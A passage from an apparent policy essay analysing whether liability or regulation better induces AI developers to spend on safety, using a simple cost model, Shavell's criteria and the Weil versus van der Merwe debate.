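where b is the accident cost that more safety spending could reduce, a covers the costs that it can't reduce, and w is the cost of running the model. The 1 is the most any customer would pay for a first unit of the product. Imposing new liability adds to both a and b. An increase in b makes safety spending more worthwhile, while an increase in a makes the whole business less profitable.

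Suppose a + w is 0.5 and b is 0.01, so the product is 0.005. If the new liability adds 0.01 to b and nothing to a, the product doubles to 0.01 and safety spending rises. If it adds 0.1 to a and only 0.001 to b, the product falls to 0.0044 and safety spending falls. Liability therefore raises safety spending most when it covers accidents the provider knows how to prevent.

The same model suggests that providers may spend too little on safety even without any change in the law. Safer AI models benefit every firm that uses them, but the provider gets only part of that benefit through bargaining. A minimum safety standard would raise spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

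The calculations cover ordinary errors, such as bad advice from a chatbot, and exclude catastrophes. Two differences seem important for larger harms. First, if the firms that use a model are too poor to pay for an accident, moving their liability to a rich provider amounts to imposing new liability, because victims can now collect. Second, if nobody knows how to prevent a particular catastrophe, liability that raises *a* and lowers output may still be useful, since it discourages companies from running the system at all.

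### What the arithmetic leaves out

A developer acts on its own estimate of the danger. If its executives think the yearly chance of a million deaths is 0.01% when it is really 0.1%, halving the risk looks worth $15 million to them instead of $150 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this could leave the most dangerous work to the most optimistic companies, because those that wrongly think their models are safe will be the most eager to release them. Executives may also give less weight to damages they would not have to pay for many years.

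Some executives do accept the risk. Kahn cites an Axios report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic have privately planned for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, and that top executives and researchers "believe a major incident is inevitable". Axios named no sources. If the report is right, they mostly expect a cyberattack that shuts down services such as banking, power or water. A rich company might be able to pay for the damage from such an attack.

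Competition can raise the cost of a precaution far above its direct cost. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue is about $5.6 billion a month. If delaying a new model by a month for testing cost it 5% of that, it would lose $280 million, almost twice what the developer in the example saves by halving the risk. Liability that applied equally to every competitor would reduce the pressure to release without delay, because rivals would have the same reason to test. It would have little effect on competitors in countries where victims can't enforce a judgment.

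Some catastrophes would also stop the courts from working. If the government collapsed in half of the cases where a million people died, the expected saving would fall from $150 million to $75 million. For human extinction, the saving would be zero no matter how much the company owns.

But other motives favor taking the precaution. If shareholders stood to lose Anthropic's entire first-day value of $1.75 trillion, halving a 0.1% yearly risk would be worth $875 million a year to them. That is nearly six times the saving in the example, but only an eighth of what the precaution is worth to society and just under its $1 billion cost.

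Executives' desire to stay alive also gives them a reason to invest in safety, but if they think only of themselves, they would pay far less than the precaution is worth. Someone who values their own life at the ordinary VSL of $14 million would pay $7,000 a year to halve a 0.1% yearly risk of human extinction, and a billionaire with a VSL of $10 billion would pay $5 million. Halving the risk is worth billions because it protects so many people.

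Many people at these companies do care about others, and they can refuse to work for a reckless one. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits Anthropic with bold stands that required substantial sacrifice and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture inadequate. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases so that safety measures could keep pace. It is hard to know how much such motives would still influence a company if a delay threatened its survival.

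### Shavell's criteria for choosing between liability and regulation

A regulator can require a precaution before anyone is hurt. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) sets out four considerations for deciding when that is better than relying on lawsuits.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If companies understand their own activities better than a regulator does, liability is attractive because it lets them choose the precautions. Companies have this advantage with most AI products, which change faster than any agency could follow. They have less of an advantage with catastrophic risks, because they don't know how dangerous their systems are either. Regulators can also narrow the gap by inspecting what happens inside companies. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier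 labs*, Anthropic announced plans to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Shavell's second consideration is whether companies can pay for the harm they cause. The largest developers can pay for most accidents, but not for the worst catastrophes.

The chance that a developer will escape a lawsuit matters for the same reason. It strengthens the case for regulation where victims never trace small frauds to an AI system, and where several companies can blame each other for misuse.

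The last consideration is administrative cost. Lawsuits cost money only after someone is hurt, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones. That is a good reason not to license every small business that uses a chatbot. But only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so supervising them would cost little compared with the possible harm.

Shavell concluded that the best policy usually combines liability with regulation. For AI, his criteria suggest relying mainly on liability for ordinary harms that victims can trace, and mainly on regulation for catastrophes.

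### The dispute between Weil and van der Merwe and colleagues

Weil wants liability to be the main way of governing AI, including its catastrophic risks. He thinks the basic problem is that developers create risks for other people without paying for them. Governments can tax carbon emissions because each tonne does about the same damage, but they can't easily tax AI risk because nobody can say how much danger a particular decision adds. But AI harms should be easier to trace to a company than climate damage is, so it is more practical to charge the company after something goes wrong.

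He also doubts that regulators can write good rules, since an agency could only require safety practices that already exist. Companies that expected to pay for harms would probably adopt most of those anyway, and would have a reason to look for better ones. Regulators must also estimate risks, and do so earlier than a jury, which knows how the system failed.

Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation to lawsuits, though they agree that lawsuits have some advantages. Courts can judge each new technology as cases arise, and companies find it harder to lobby judges in 50 states than one agency. The prospect of damages also encourages companies to obey safety rules that a regulator would struggle to enforce. Against lawsuits, they cite the limits on what companies can pay, the difficulty of proving causation, and harms such as election interference that don't injure anyone in a way courts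 recognise. They add that the experts a court would need to hear often have close ties to the companies.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could discourage work that would do more good than harm, because developers don't receive all of the benefits of AI. Weil would subsidise such work directly instead of letting companies pass their accident costs on to others. His answer is better in theory, but it depends on governments identifying the right projects.

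Weil concedes the problem of rare near misses, and also that liability works poorly if governments take over AI development or if foreign spies steal a model that no private company could have protected. He would also publicly fund safety research, since competitors share its benefits, and might regulate the release of open models directly.

The disagreement about catastrophes is therefore partly about which law to assume. Weil's argument depends on compulsory insurance and punitive damages for near misses, neither of which exists for AI. If legislatures adopted both, the gap between $150 million and $7 billion could narrow considerably. Under current law, van der Merwe and colleagues have the stronger argument.

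Regulation of this kind barely exists in the United States either. Gan describes an accord from September 2026 in which six AI and chip companies promised the White House they would monitor their models and let independent auditors assess their controls. The accord does not set an amount they should spend on safety. A rule requiring a minimum would be hard to enforce, because research that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too.

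Requiring a specific precaution would be easier than relying on damages. Suppose a regulator ordered the precaution that costs $1 billion a year and had a 50% chance each year of catching a developer that ignored the order. A fine of $2 billion would be enough to make the developer comply, and a company with $300 billion could pay it. Damages could provide the same incentive only if the company had $2 trillion to lose, because it pays them only in the rare year when the disaster happens.

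The regulator would first have to decide whether the precaution was worth ordering. The precaution fails a cost-benefit test if each death is valued at $1.5 million, but passes easily at $14 million.
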